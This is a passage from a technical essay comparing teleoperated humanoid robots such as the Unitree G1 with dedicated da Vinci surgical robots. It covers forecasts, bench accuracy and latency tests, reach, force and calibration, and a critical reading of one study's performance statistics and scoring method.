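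Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, said in January 2026 that none of the companies building humanoids knew how to make them smart enough to be useful. This matters less for a teleoperated robot, since the surgeon does the thinking, but Yip's essay relies on industrial humanoids becoming smart. According to the same digest, the robots' AI models can do familiar complex tasks but are very likely to fail at unfamiliar ones, and Hurst thinks it is a mistake to expect more data to fix this. There are some signs of improvement. The company Physical Intelligence reported that one of its models nearly managed to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, which it had not been trained to do, though surgery would require better performance than that.

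Few people outside the San Diego team seem to have discussed the pig operations in detail. On the podcast Code & Cure, an AI researcher and an emergency physician liked the idea of a robot that could move around the table and use ordinary tools in an ordinary room. But they also dwelt on four problems that Liang and colleagues report: the robot's short reach, repeated recalibration, overheating and the difficulty of sterilising it.

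Supporters of dedicated robots can also point out that these machines are still improving. Johnson & Johnson's Ottava, which received permission to go on sale in the United States in July 2026, has its arms built into the operating table. DoNews reports that the company aims to cut the space the robot takes up by about half. In September, Intuitive announced European clearance for force feedback on da Vinci 5 (Nordqvist, 2026, *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*). The feedback lets surgeons feel how hard an instrument is pressing or pulling, which the G1 system doesn't do. DoNews is otherwise enthusiastic about humanoids, but it concludes that being smaller and cheaper should not be humanoids' only selling point.

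Dedicated surgical robots could also use general-purpose AI. In *General-purpose foundation models for increased autonomy in robot-assisted surgery*, Schmidgall, Kim and colleagues (2024) proposed training such models for the surgical robots that hospitals already use. Ji Woong Kim later led a project in which an AI system controlled a da Vinci robot during part of a gallbladder removal on tissue outside the body. Surgical companies have been reluctant to share their data, but Kim told Ars Technica in *Experimental surgery performed by AI-driven surgical robot* that researchers could record surgeons using ordinary hand-held instruments fitted with motion sensors. Conventional robot arms could then reproduce the movements.

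This would weaken Yip's argument considerably, since it offers a way to collect a lot of data without giving the robot human hands. In the interview with Oitzman, Yip also hoped to take an automated procedure designed for da Vinci and "copy and paste it" onto a humanoid. If skills can move that easily between different kinds of robot, da Vinci could presumably use what humanoids learn too.

The best argument for humanoids is scale. Liu Yang puts the number of da Vinci systems installed worldwide at just over 10,000 after more than 20 years. According to *Media Monitor*, Morgan Stanley projects nearly a billion humanoids by 2050. Even if that forecast is a hundred times too high, manufacturers would make far more humanoid arms than any surgical company could match, and they could spend far more on improving them. However, makers of dedicated robots could buy the same cheap motors and sensors.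 Mass production would help humanoids most if surgeons could use the whole robot without much modification, and the pig operations suggest that they can't yet.

### Humanoids as assistants

Cho, Mangulabnan and colleagues (2026) see "complementary rather than competing roles" for humanoids and other surgical robots. In *Humanoid Robots as First Assistants in Endoscopic Surgery*, they describe a teleoperated G1 holding the camera for a surgeon operating on a cadaver's sinuses. They concluded that a humanoid's advantage is versatility rather than high precision.

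They reason that surgeons, nurses and anaesthetists already know how to share a crowded space and hand things to one another. A dedicated robot disrupts that routine because staff have to dock it, cover it with sterile sheets and stand where its arms allow. A humanoid assistant could instead take a person's place. Many of that person's jobs require adaptability more than accuracy to a fraction of a millimetre, so a humanoid's main weakness, its imprecision, would matter less.

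People who want humanoids to operate tend to agree that they should start with supporting jobs. Yip's essay suggests having them hold an ultrasound probe or a camera, or hand over instruments as a scrub nurse does. These jobs are tiring, and they occupy surgeons and nurses who could be treating other patients. Liang expects hospitals to use humanoids first for carrying things, holding cameras, pulling tissue aside, operating equipment and helping with examinations. Legs could help the robot climb stairs and step over obstacles in this work, though a robot that stands at the table for an hour hardly needs them. Liang expects each job to have its own AI model, running on the same body and basic software. Liu Yang also wants the humanoid to begin as a kind of senior nurse.

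A teleoperated assistant doesn't reduce the number of staff an operation needs. In the cadaver operation, a trained researcher controlled the G1 throughout, so the surgeon's assistant wore a headset instead of standing at the table. That could help if the assistant were far away or could cover several hospitals in a day. To relieve a shortage of nurses, though, the robot would have to do most of the work safely by itself, next to an open or inflated abdomen. A humanoid therefore needs autonomy sooner for assisting than for operating, because the surgeon who controls an operating robot is needed anyway.

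Assisting can also cause harm. A robot that hands over the wrong forceps wastes a few seconds, but one that pulls too hard on the liver can make it bleed. It makes sense for humanoids to start with passing and fetching instruments, and to treat holding tissue inside the body as a more demanding job.

### Musk's forecast and Liang's reply

If Elon Musk is right, humanoids will only assist surgeons for a short time. In a post on 28 April 2025, he predicted that robots would surpass the best surgeons within about five years, according to LatestLY's *Elon Musk Says Robots Will Surpass Best Human Surgeons Within 5 Years*. He gave the example of Neuralink, the brain-implant company he co-founded, which he said had to use a robot to insert electrodes because people could not do it. The example supports the use of robots in general, but it is a poor argument for humanoids because Neuralink's robot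 was built specifically for that task.

The post did not mention humanoids. In January 2026, Musk shortened his forecast to three years and applied it to Optimus, the humanoid Tesla is developing, as eWeek reported in *Elon Musk Predicts Robots Will Be Better Surgeons Than Humans* (2026). This moved the date from about April 2030 to January 2029. Musk has a large financial interest in the outcome. Tesla's future growth is supposed to come from humanoids, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Elon Musk’s robot army would be his most ambitious plan yet* (2026), and 动脉网 reports that Musk's pay depends partly on Optimus's success.

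Liang disagrees with the five-year forecast. Liang told DoNews that precise movement is only part of surgery. A robot working alone would also have to recognise the anatomy and deal with the unexpected, and someone would have to settle who is responsible when it harms a patient. Liang thinks basic hospital work, teleoperation by surgeons and low-risk assistance are more realistic for now.

The point about anatomy matters especially in gallbladder surgery, because surgeons can easily mistake one duct for another. Better image recognition could help, and AI has been improving quickly enough that it would be rash to rule out Musk's date on technical grounds alone. But Musk's forecast is about surpassing the best surgeons, and showing that would take large trials in patients. Nordqvist reports that, as of September 2026, surgeons still control the robots in hospitals and nobody has used a humanoid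 to remove a patient's gallbladder.

### Where the views part

Da Vinci is more precise today, so the disagreement is about how much precision an operation needs and whether a larger humanoid with better motors would reach that level. If the remaining difference in precision didn't affect patients, a hospital could reasonably choose the humanoid for other reasons. A humanoid assistant could be less precise, at least when it isn't touching tissue.

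The humanoid's great advantage is supposed to be that it fits existing instruments and operating rooms. Broderick told ABC News that the space constraints of traditional robotic surgery "didn't exist" with the G1. That advantage shrinks if every instrument needs an adapter and every robot needs a new kind of sterile cover, or if dedicated robots keep getting smaller. Hospitals can also already buy dedicated camera holders, so a humanoid assistant would have to do several jobs well enough to free a person for most of an operation.

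Surgeons can control both humanoids and dedicated robots over a network, so remote surgery favours the humanoid only where its portability matters. Yip's argument about autonomy depends on surgical skills learned with human-like arms being hard to transfer to other machines. If they transfer easily, dedicated robots could benefit too.

The G1's price is low, but Liang told DoNews that the final cost is impossible to estimate, since sterile parts, backup systems, certification, maintenance and training would all add to it. Liang and colleagues also acknowledge in the paper that humanoids may be cheap partly because their makers haven't faced the regulation and liability that surgical companies face. A hospital could spread the cost over several jobs if the same robot moved supplies in the morning and assisted in surgery in the afternoon, but it would have to clean the robot thoroughly in between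 and could not use it for both at once.

Dedicated robots are furthest ahead in proof of safety. They have been used in millions of operations on patients, while humanoids have been tried in a handful of experiments on animals and cadavers. Humanoids' versatility may also make them harder to approve. A regulator can test da Vinci with a fixed set of instruments for a stated list of operations, but a humanoid's instruments, software and duties could all change after approval. Liu Yang regards humanoid surgical robots as an entirely new category of device, and Linyan has begun talking to Chinese regulators about how to assess one.

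## How precisely the humanoid moved its instruments

Shanglei Liu, one of the San Diego study's senior authors, considers the humanoid as precise as a surgical robot, according to UC San Diego. Michael Yip, another senior author, told Oitzman that it is less accurate than da Vinci. The team measured the G1's movements on a laboratory bench before the pig operations, and the results that Liang and colleagues report mostly support Yip. Some of these results are easy to misread, though, because they don't measure the same thing as the figures usually given for da Vinci.

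### Lines and circles

The engineers attached a reflective marker to the tip of an instrument and tracked it with motion-capture cameras. The robot moved the tip along preset paths, either a straight line 100 mm long or a circle 80 mm across, while the shaft pivoted at a fixed point. The robot repeated each path three times.

The tip strayed from the lines by 1.30 mm. It missed the circles' intended 40 mm radius by 10.40 mm, or 26%. Both figures are root-mean-square averages, which give large errors more weight. The circles were still nearly flat, with the tip straying 1.23 mm from the plane.

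Liang and colleagues put the positional accuracy of clinical surgical robots at about 1 mm, so it would be easy to conclude that the humanoid is only 0.3 mm worse in a straight line. But the 1.30 mm describes how straight the lines were, not whether they were in the right place. To check that, the team would have had to work out exactly how the cameras' coordinates lined up with the robot's, which would have introduced errors of its own. They compared each path with the straight line that fitted it best instead. If **p** is a measured point on the path, **m** the average of all the points and **v** an arrow of length 1 along the fitted line, the error at that point is

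*d* = ‖(**p** − **m**) − ((**p** − **m**) · **v**) **v**‖

The second term is the part of the distance from **m** that runs along the line, so subtracting it leaves only the sideways part. A perfectly straight path would have an error of zero even if it was 10 mm too far to the left or too short. The recorded paths were too short, at about 94 mm instead of 100. Unless the team trimmed its recordings, at least one end of each line was 3 mm or more from where it should have been.

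The circle test is stricter. The team chose the best-fitting centre for each circle but kept the radius at 40 mm, so the error includes mistakes in size and shape but not in position. A perfectly round circle would need a radius of about 30 or 50 mm to produce an error of 10.40 mm. If the circles had only shrunk by 6%, as the lines did, the error would have been 2.4 mm, so something else must have distorted them too.

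The da Vinci's 1 mm figure comes from a different kind of test. In *Comparing the accuracy of the da Vinci Xi and da Vinci Si*, Webster and colleagues compared the measured position of the instrument tip with the readings from the robot's joints. They found that the Xi can keep its average error below a millimetre. The older Si was accurate only if nobody moved the joints that staff use to set up its arms. The bench test produced no comparable figure for the G1.

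Webster and colleagues also argue, in the humanoid's favour, that a surgeon who is watching the instrument's tip doesn't need the robot to calculate its exact position. The tip only has to follow the surgeon's hand movements faithfully. Absolute accuracy becomes necessary when software guides the instrument from scans or operates by itself. A constant position error of several millimetres might therefore make little difference to a surgeon at a console. But a 100 mm movement that comes out at 94 mm, or a circle with the wrong radius, is an error in the movement itself. The surgeon can correct it by watching the screen, though this takes attention.

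Nobody made such corrections during the bench test, so the tip probably got closer to where the surgeon wanted it in the pigs than on the bench. Yip is right about the machine, but Liu's statement could still be true of a surgeon and a humanoid together if the surgeon's corrections make up for the robot's errors. The bench test can't show whether they do.

Da Vinci hardware also has position errors. Cui, Cartucho and colleagues (2022) report in *Caveats on the first-generation da Vinci Research Kit* that the kit's tip can be up to 1.02 mm from where the robot's readings place it. Cables drive the kit's joints, and the sensors sit next to the motors, so they don't detect stretch or friction in the cables. They also don't detect when the shaft shifts sideways in its loose-fitting port or bends a little as it presses on something. Both problems affect most keyhole instruments, including those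 the G1 held.

### Delay

Using high-speed video, the team also measured a latency of 156 ms between the movement of the operator's hand and that of the G1's. A latency below 150 ms is desirable for surgical robots, according to research cited by Liang and colleagues. The extra 6 ms means little, because it is shorter than the roughly 8 ms between frames of the 120-frame-per-second video.

The faster the surgeon moves, the farther the instrument tip lags because of the 156 ms delay. At 50 mm per second, the tip is about 8 mm behind where the surgeon has directed it. At 10 mm per second, a more likely speed for careful dissection, it is less than 2 mm behind, so a surgeon can compensate by slowing down. The surgeon sees each movement more than 156 ms after making it, because the measurement ends when the robot moves and the picture still has to travel from the camera to the headset.

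Faster calculation would not shorten the delay much. The control program takes about 24 ms per cycle, including 11 ms to work out where the robot's wrist should go. If those 24 ms are part of the 156 ms delay, about 130 ms come from elsewhere, probably the network and the robot's own motors and controllers. Liang and colleagues note that delays of hundreds of milliseconds are common when people teleoperate humanoids, so the G1's delay was fairly short for a humanoid. But participants in the team's earlier study, *LapSurgie*, named delay and lower precision as the main ways the humanoid fell short of the research kit. Operating over a long distance would add to the delay.

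### How the software works out where the tip is

The robot's head camera locates the ports from printed markers, and the control program then searches for the hand position that will put the instrument's tip where the surgeon wants it. No sensor measures the tip's position during an operation, so the program calculates it from the positions of the hand and port and the instrument's dimensions.

The ArtiSential instrument has a joint between its handle and its shaft. The robot holds the handle, and because the shaft must pass through the port, the port determines which way it points. The tip lies farther along the same line. Liang and colleagues write this as

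tip = joint + (*L* / *A*) × (port − joint)

where "tip", "joint" and "port" are positions in space, *A* is the distance from the joint to the port and *L* is the distance from the joint to the tip. In other words, the formula starts at the joint and follows the shaft through the port for its full length. The paper describes *A* as a length measured on the tool, but it gets shorter as the instrument slides in, so the program has to keep updating it. The same formula can be rearranged as

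tip = (*L* / *A*) × port − (*L* / *A* − 1) × joint

Suppose that the joint is 250 mm from the port and 400 mm from the tip, which leaves 150 mm of the instrument inside the patient. Liang and colleagues don't give these lengths, but they are reasonable for an adult. *L* / *A* is then 1.6, and the formula becomes

tip = 1.6 × port − 0.6 × joint

If the robot's estimate of the port's position is 5 mm off to one side, the calculated tip position will be off by 8 mm. A 5 mm error in the hand's position shifts it by only 3 mm. The port's position is also harder to determine, because the robot has to estimate it from a camera image, while sensors in the arm joints measure the hand's position. Liang and colleagues add that the system is particularly sensitive to errors in the port's orientation. With 150 mm of the instrument inside the body, a one-degree error in the shaft's direction moves the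 tip by 2.6 mm.

An 8 mm sideways error matters less if it stays constant, because every calculated position is then wrong by the same amount in the same direction, and the instrument still reproduces the surgeon's movements at nearly the right size. But if the port moves during the operation, as it did whenever the pigs breathed or the robot's base drifted, the instrument's tip can move when the surgeon hasn't.

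Liang and colleagues attribute the bench errors mainly to their model of the instrument, whose dimensions they had to measure by hand, and partly to mistakes in locating the port. Under the formula, if the instrument in the example were 391 mm long from joint to tip instead of 400, the factor would be 0.564 instead of 0.6, and every sideways movement would be 6% too short. A port 6 mm farther along the shaft than the position used by the program would have about the same effect. The lines on the bench were also 6% too short, so a mistake this small could explain them, though the match doesn't prove that the team made either one.

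### Reach

The formula also shows why the G1's short arms matter. With the same lengths as before, moving the tip 100 mm to one side takes about 167 mm of hand movement the other way (100 / 0.6). Keyhole surgery usually requires an instrument to swing through 60 to 90 degrees, which would move the hand 250 to 354 mm from one side to the other. The G1's arm is about 450 mm long, but it can't use all of that length because the hand also has to hold the instrument at the right angle and stay clear of the other arm.

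*Humanoids for Robot-Assisted Surgery* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), from the same San Diego team, lists 450 mm as the length of one arm. The G1 is short, but the pig study makes it seem shorter than it is by comparing that figure with an adult's full arm span.

Pushing the instrument in deeper reduces how far the hand has to move but makes errors larger. With 150 mm of the instrument outside the port and 250 mm inside, the hand has to move only 60 mm to move the tip 100 mm sideways, but the same 5 mm error in the port's position puts the tip 13 mm off target. The surgeon can't choose the depth freely, since it depends mostly on where the organ is.

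To compare the space the instruments can reach, Liang and colleagues modelled the research kit's workspace as a cone with a rounded base, 100 degrees wide and 20 cm long, with a volume of 5,985 cubic centimetres. For the G1, they had a computer try a dense grid of hand positions and keep those the arm could reach without colliding or bending a joint too far. The G1's workspace matched the kit's for some port positions but was smaller for others, and it shrank as the port came closer to the robot's chest. Surgeons would therefore have to choose port positions partly to suit the robot.

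Zhang and colleagues estimate that each instrument needs 392 to 532 cubic centimetres of space to remove a gallbladder, less than a tenth of the kit's volume. They simulated three operations on a computer model of a man 180 cm tall, with two humanoids sharing the ports. For each port, they picked 10,000 random positions and angles of the instrument's tip within the necessary space and checked how many the robot could reach. They tested the G1 and two larger Unitree humanoids, the H1 and the H1-2. The table gives the range of results across the ports after a program had found the best place for the robot to stand and the best angle for mounting the instruments.

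| | Space needed per port | G1 (0.45 m arms) | H1-2 (0.685 m arms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallbladder removal | 392–532 cm³ | 88–91% | 90–97% |
| Groin hernia repair | 865–874 cm³ | 87–94% | 83–87% |
| Sleeve gastrectomy (removing part of the stomach) | 2,290–3,009 cm³ | 68–78% | 71–87% |

The H1 reached about 10% at best. Each arm has only four joints, too few to put the hand in the right place at the right angle.

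Longer arms helped only a little, and not in both procedures. The H1-2 did a few percentage points better than the G1 in gallbladder removal but worse in hernia repair. The robot's position made a bigger difference. When the researchers simply pointed the robots at the middle of the working area, the G1 reached only 70 to 84% of the gallbladder targets and the H1-2 only 49 to 77%. This fits with the pig surgeries, where people had to keep repositioning the G1. A bigger humanoid may not solve the problem by itself, since it would also have to stand in the right place.

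Zhang and colleagues call their percentages an optimistic upper bound. The simulation did not check whether the two robots would collide, and it counted a target as reachable even if the robot might not reach it accurately. An arm that can reach a spot also may not be able to push or pull hard enough there.

### Force and touch

The surgeons in the pig study found the G1 weak. Unitree says each arm can carry at most about 3 kg, and the mount, its small motor and the instrument use up some of that.

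The depth of the instrument also affects how much force reaches its tip. With 250 mm outside the port and 150 mm inside, the shaft acts as a lever that makes a sideways push at the handle 1.7 times as strong at the tip, ignoring friction. With the lengths reversed, only 60% of the force reaches the tip. The robot is therefore weakest when it works deep in the abdomen with its arms stretched out. Electric motors also heat up when they hold an arm still against a load, which may be why the robot sometimes overheated.

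A surgeon holding a keyhole instrument feels at least some of the tissue's resistance through the handle. When the humanoid holds the handle, the surgeon at the console feels none of it. Surgeons using da Vinci robots also felt none until da Vinci 5 added force feedback. The review *Learning Curve for Robotic Colorectal Surgery* describes judging force by eye as a skill with its own learning curve and predicts that the new feedback will shorten surgeons' training.

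The lack of touch is a bigger handicap with a weak robot, because when the tip stops moving, the surgeon has to work out from the picture whether the tissue is resisting or the arm has run out of strength or reach. Adding force feedback to the humanoid would be difficult as long as it uses ordinary hand instruments, because a sensor in the robot's wrist would also pick up friction in the port, resistance in the instrument's cables and the push of the body wall against the shaft. The body wall always pushes on the shaft when the instrument's wrist bends, because the port has to hold the shaft in place while the robot turns the handle. A sensor near the tip would avoid most of these extra forces, but it would require a special instrument.

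### Faults of the G1 and faults of humanoids

The short arms, low strength and overheating are faults of the G1. Another humanoid could be better in each respect; the H1-2, for example, can carry 7 kg per arm. The poorly known dimensions of the instruments are a problem separate from the robot. The manufacturer could publish the dimensions, or engineers could use open-source instruments with known dimensions, as Liang and colleagues suggest. Unlike a human surgeon, a humanoid would still need an accurate model of every instrument it picked up.

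Calibration can also make the arms much more accurate. In *Whole-Body Elasto-Geometrical Calibration of Wheeled Humanoid Robots*, Zha, Lu and colleagues (2026) calibrated two wheeled humanoids made by their employer, the Chinese company AgiBot. They moved each robot into up to 95 poses, measured the positions of its hands with an optical tracker, and calculated corrections for the lengths and angles of its parts and for how much its joints flex. The corrections reduced the average error from 11.3–31.1 mm to 0.50–1.11 mm on poses that had not been used to calculate them.

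Before the correction, an AgiBot robot's hand could be 3 cm from where its software calculated it to be. The G1 comes from another company and may be more or less accurate. A remaining hand error of 1 mm would move the tip by 0.6 mm in the example above. But the engineers measured the AgiBot robots while they stood still, and surgery involves continuous movement and changing loads. Putting a 5 kg weight in each hand increased one robot's uncorrected errors by about a quarter and also increased its corrected errors.

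The San Diego team could probably correct part of the G1's error in a similar way. The error on the circles was roughly the same size in all three attempts, which suggests a consistent mistake in the model of the robot or its instrument more than random wobbling. Engineers can usually measure and remove a consistent mistake without the better hardware that reducing random errors would require.

Legs make it harder for a humanoid to position its hands accurately. *Humanoid Robot Whole-body Geometric Calibration with Embedded Sensors and a Single Plane* (2025) explains that the position of a hand depends on every joint from the feet upwards. The body also doesn't stay quite still, so engineers have to measure the body's position again in each pose. Calibration can still work well, and Zha and colleagues cite one that reduced the error to 2.2 mm on TALOS, a legged humanoid. A wheeled base or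 a rigid stand would avoid much of the problem.

Every humanoid also lacks da Vinci's mechanical pivot, but software can hold a pivot well if the arm is stiff and accurate. Rodriguez, Mazza and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source Robotics Research Platform for Autonomous Laparoscopic Surgery*, used an ordinary industrial arm to grasp and pull bowel in a model, in tissue outside the body and in live pigs. Their program calculates the speed and rotation of the robot's hand directly from the movement the surgeon wants at the instrument's tip, without the search that the San Diego program performs. The shaft stayed within 1 mm of the intended pivot in all three settings. They also point out that mechanical pivots are bulky and restrict where the instruments can go.

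However, Rodriguez and colleagues calculated that distance from the arm's own joint readings, so their result shows that the arm moved as commanded, but not that the intended pivot matched the port's actual position. The deviations were slightly larger in the live pigs, which they attribute to soft tissue and pressure at the port. A humanoid also has to locate a moving port, and its own body may be moving too.

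Better tracking of the ports would help with both movements, and Liang and colleagues list it among the improvements they want to make. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a humanoid could extend its reach by moving its whole body during an operation, which an arm fixed in one place can't do. The humanoid would then have to remeasure the ports' positions after each move, or track them well enough to continue without pausing.

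## How surgeons performed on the humanoid, on da Vinci and by hand

Nobody corrected the robot's errors in the bench tests, so those tests don't measure how well a person can work with it. Before the pig operations, Liang and colleagues had volunteers do each of two training exercises with the humanoid, with a da Vinci robot and by hand. In both exercises, people made fewer errors with the humanoid than by hand. They made about as many errors with it as with a research robot built from old da Vinci parts, but did far worse with it than with a da Vinci Xi, which hospitals use.

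### Moving rings

The first exercise comes from *LapSurgie*, the group's October 2025 paper. Four pegs stand in a square, 40 mm apart, and two of them hold rubber rings. The participant lifts a ring with one instrument, passes it to the other instrument and puts it on the opposite peg, then does the same with the second ring. The participant loses points for each mistake: five for dropping a ring outside the pegs, four for stretching it during the handover, three for a collision or for displacing one of the straws that raise the rings off the board, and two for a failed pick-up or for stretching a ring on a peg.

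For *LapSurgie*, 12 novices and two surgeons practised for about five minutes with each method, then did two trial runs and eight that counted. The novices averaged 5.78 error points per run with the humanoid, 5.11 with the da Vinci Research Kit and 8.19 by hand. They were slowest with the humanoid, at 100 seconds, against 46 with the kit and 78 by hand.

The paper's statistics don't support its conclusion that the humanoid was "significantly outperforming manual operation". If the two methods were equally accurate, a gap in errors at least as large as the novices' would occur about 13% of the time. The paper also highlights that the surgeons' error rate was lowest on the humanoid, but that result comes from two people.

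The 2026 study used the same exercise with 12 novices and six surgeons:

| | Research kit | Humanoid | By hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error points per run, everyone | 4.59 | 4.53 | 7.03 |
| Novices | 5.00 | 5.49 | 7.91 |
| Surgeons | 3.77 | 2.61 | 5.26 |
| Seconds per run, everyone | 43.01 | 74.67 | 64.22 |
| Novices | 45.37 | 89.23 | 75.43 |
| Surgeons | 38.3 | 45.5 | 41.8 |

The evidence that people made fewer errors with the humanoid than by hand is stronger this time, since chance alone would produce such a gap only about 1.4% of the time. People were 10 seconds slower with the humanoid than by hand, but that difference could easily be due to chance. They were clearly slower with the humanoid than with the kit, and the reported statistics imply that all 12 novices were faster with the kit.

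The two studies may not be independent. Both had 12 novices, with similar results. Liang and colleagues write that each participant did six runs, but if their error counts are totals per person, those counts fit the scores per run only if each person did about 7.5 runs. This would make sense if some participants did eight runs, as in *LapSurgie*, and newcomers did six. The 2026 result would then include data from the earlier study and only partly replicate it.

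The surgeons' low error score on the humanoid is also weaker evidence than Liang and colleagues suggest when they take it as "strong support for precise manipulation with sufficient expertise". Only six surgeons took part, and the reported effect size implies that a gap this large between the humanoid and the kit would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

People scored equally with the humanoid and the kit but made different kinds of mistakes. They averaged 7.44 collisions with the kit and 3.33 with the humanoid. They made most other mistakes more often with the humanoid, averaging 5.44 failed pick-ups against 3.17 with the kit, 2.39 rings stretched on a peg against 0.78, and 1.11 drops against 0.28. They even dropped more rings with the humanoid than by hand.

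Excluding collisions, people lost about twice as many points with the humanoid as with the kit. The tie therefore depends on deducting three points for a collision and two for a failed pick-up. That weighting may be sensible, since an instrument that hits an organ can injure it, but repeatedly failing to grip tissue is also a problem in surgery. People may have hit fewer things with the humanoid because they were moving more slowly.

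### Peg transfer

The second exercise is part of the Fundamentals of Laparoscopic Surgery, an exam that trainee general surgeons in the United States have had to pass since 2010 to qualify for board certification. The participant picks up six small objects one at a time, passes each from one instrument to the other in mid-air, sets it on a peg on the far side of the board, and then moves all six back. The exam allows 300 seconds for this exercise, but the San Diego team let participants continue past that limit.

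Eight junior and five senior surgeons took part, this time with a da Vinci Xi as the dedicated robot. Errors were drops, collisions and failed pick-ups.

| | Da Vinci Xi | Humanoid | By hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds, everyone | 118.2 | 560.1 | 877.8 |
| Junior surgeons | 146.7 | 765.1 | 1,234.2 |
| Senior surgeons | 78.4 | 273.0 | 450.2 |
| Errors, everyone | 1.33 | 6.25 | 17.45 |
| Junior surgeons | 1.57 | 8.71 | 24.83 |
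| Senior surgeons | 1.00 | 2.80 | 8.60 |

On average, people took nearly five times as long with the humanoid as with da Vinci and made nearly five times as many errors. The senior surgeons, who are the most likely to operate with such a robot, took three and a half times as long with the humanoid.

The overall averages match the two groups' averages only if seven juniors, not eight, used the robots and only six worked by hand. Two of the 13 surgeons are therefore missing from the manual results. If they gave up, working by hand was even harder than it appears from the table, but they may have dropped out for an unrelated reason.

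Some people were also extremely slow. The standard deviation for the humanoid, a measure of how far times spread around the average, was 595.5 seconds, more than the average of about 560 seconds. A few very long attempts must have pulled the average up, so a typical surgeon probably took less time than the average.

The order of the three methods is still fairly secure. The statistics imply that all 11 people with complete results were faster with da Vinci than with the humanoid, and that all 11 made fewer errors with the humanoid than by hand. It is less certain that people were faster with the humanoid than by hand, especially among the seniors. The seniors averaged 177 seconds faster with the humanoid, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 557 seconds faster to 203 seconds slower.

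### The research kit is not a current da Vinci

The humanoid matched the research kit only in the weighted error score, and people finished the ring exercise with the kit in a little over half the time it took with the humanoid. *LapSurgie* calls the kit the "current gold standard", but it is an older laboratory robot, so the matching score doesn't show that the humanoid is already as accurate as the robots in hospitals.

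Liang and colleagues attribute the larger gap in the peg exercise to the Xi being a more mature product. That probably explains much of it, but the exercise and the participants changed along with the robot. Peg transfer takes longer and involves more varied wrist movements than moving two rings, which could expose more of the humanoid's delay and its imprecise model of the instruments. The team would have needed the same people to do the same exercise on both the kit and the Xi to separate these causes.

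The Xi is the relevant comparison for a hospital choosing between a humanoid and a dedicated robot, and surgeons performed much worse on the humanoid than on the Xi.

### How the team scored peg transfer

*Transference of skills in robotic vs. laparoscopic simulation*, a randomised trial, gives the usual way to score the exercise, which it applied to both hand instruments and a da Vinci:

score = 300 − seconds − 10 × errors

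In that trial, an error was an object that the student dropped out of view or didn't transfer. Applying the formula to the San Diego averages, with all three kinds of error counted, gives 300 − 560.1 − 62.5 = −322.6 for the humanoid, −752.3 by hand and 168.5 for da Vinci. Even the seniors score −1 with the humanoid.

Because so many attempts ran past 300 seconds, Liang and colleagues replaced the formula with one that runs from 0 to 100. They placed each time on a scale from the fastest attempt (0) to the slowest (1), did the same with the errors, and gave the two equal weight:

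score = 100 × (1 − (*t*′ + *e*′) / 2)

Here *t*′ is the rescaled time and *e*′ the rescaled number of errors. A surgeon who was fastest and made the fewest errors would score 100, and one who was slowest and made the most would score 0.

| | Da Vinci Xi | Humanoid | By hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual score, everyone | 168.5 | −322.6 | −752.3 |
| Usual score, senior surgeons | 211.6 | −1.0 | −236.2 |
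| Rescaled score, everyone | 97.67 | 85.39 | 70.47 |
| Rescaled score, senior surgeons | 98.69 | 93.57 | 85.61 |

The new score avoids negative numbers and keeps the same ranking, but it makes the humanoid look much closer to da Vinci than it was. A senior surgeon scored 93.57 with the humanoid in 273 seconds and 98.69 with da Vinci in 78 seconds.

This happens because the worst attempts set the bottom of the scale. The published averages imply that the fastest attempt took about 50 seconds, the slowest took about 45 minutes, and the most errors anyone made was about 63. On a scale that long, an extra minute lowers a score by only 1.1 points. If the slowest surgeon had stopped after 20 minutes, everyone else's score would have changed.

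The rescaling also gives errors more weight relative to time. Each error lowers the score by about 0.8 points, as much as 42 extra seconds would, whereas in the usual formula an error counts as much as 10 extra seconds. Liang and colleagues define *e* as the number of drops, but the published scores match what the formula gives when *e* is the total number of errors. These scores aren't comparable with those from other studies of peg transfer, and the times are a better guide.

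### How hard the surgeons found it

The five senior surgeons also rated each method's workload after the peg exercise. The scale appears to run to 10, as it did in *LapSurgie*. A high score is good on the performance item and bad on all the others.

| | Da Vinci Xi | Humanoid | By hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 2.0 | 5.4 | 8.8 |
| Physical demand | 1.6 | 4.4 | 8.2 |
| Time pressure | 1.6 | 4.0 | 7.4 |
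| Effort | 2.2 | 5.6 | 8.8 |
| Frustration | 1.4 | 4.2 | 8.6 |
| Own performance | 9.2 | 6.0 | 3.4 |

Surgeons rated the humanoid about halfway between da Vinci and operating by hand on every question. Participants in the two exercises complained of its slow response, its short reach and controls that were less intuitive than da Vinci's. The surgeons knew which method they were rating and may well have used da Vinci for years.

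The ratings for working by hand are odd. Senior surgeons routinely do keyhole surgery by hand, and peg transfer is a trainee exercise. So it's hard to believe they would normally rate it 8.8 for mental demand and 8.6 for frustration, or need seven and a half minutes to finish it.

### What "by hand" meant

The instruments are probably the explanation. People working by hand used wristed instruments like the ones the humanoid held, rather than the straight graspers that surgeons train with, and had about five minutes to practice. *LapSurgie* describes wristed hand instruments as "very difficult to use without extensive training".

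In SAGES's *Technical Skills Proficiency-Based Training Curriculum* (updated 2019), the training target for peg transfer with straight instruments is 48 seconds, two experts' average time, without dropping anything out of view. Beginners need about 57 attempts to meet the curriculum's standard. Cassera, Zheng and Swanstrom's *Data based self study guidelines for the fundamentals of laparoscopic surgery examination* reports an average of 84 seconds across 1,048 exams that final-year trainees took in 2010.

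In *Learning curve of surgical novices using the single-port platform SymphonX*, students with no experience averaged 299 seconds on their first attempt with ordinary keyhole instruments and 208 on their third. Senior surgeons using the humanoid took 273 seconds, only slightly less than the students' first-attempt average.

*Comparison of learning curves and cross-over effects using articulating laparoscopic instruments* (Bereuter, Ceron Malpica and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in Dresden in which 53 medical students trained with either straight instruments or wristed ones from ArtiSential, the brand that the humanoid used. The students had three sessions, with up to 30 minutes for each exercise, and then took a test with both kinds of instrument.

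| Peg transfer | Instrument | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Expert target (SAGES) | Straight | 48 |
| Final-year trainees (Cassera and colleagues) | Straight | 84 |
| Students trained with straight instruments (Bereuter and colleagues) | Straight | 83 or 109 |
| Students trained with ArtiSential (Bereuter and colleagues) | ArtiSential | 167 |
| Students trained with straight instruments (Bereuter and colleagues) | ArtiSential | 413 |
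| Senior surgeons (Liang and colleagues) | Wristed, by hand | 450 |
| Senior surgeons (Liang and colleagues) | Wristed, held by humanoid | 273 |
| Senior surgeons (Liang and colleagues) | Da Vinci Xi | 78 |

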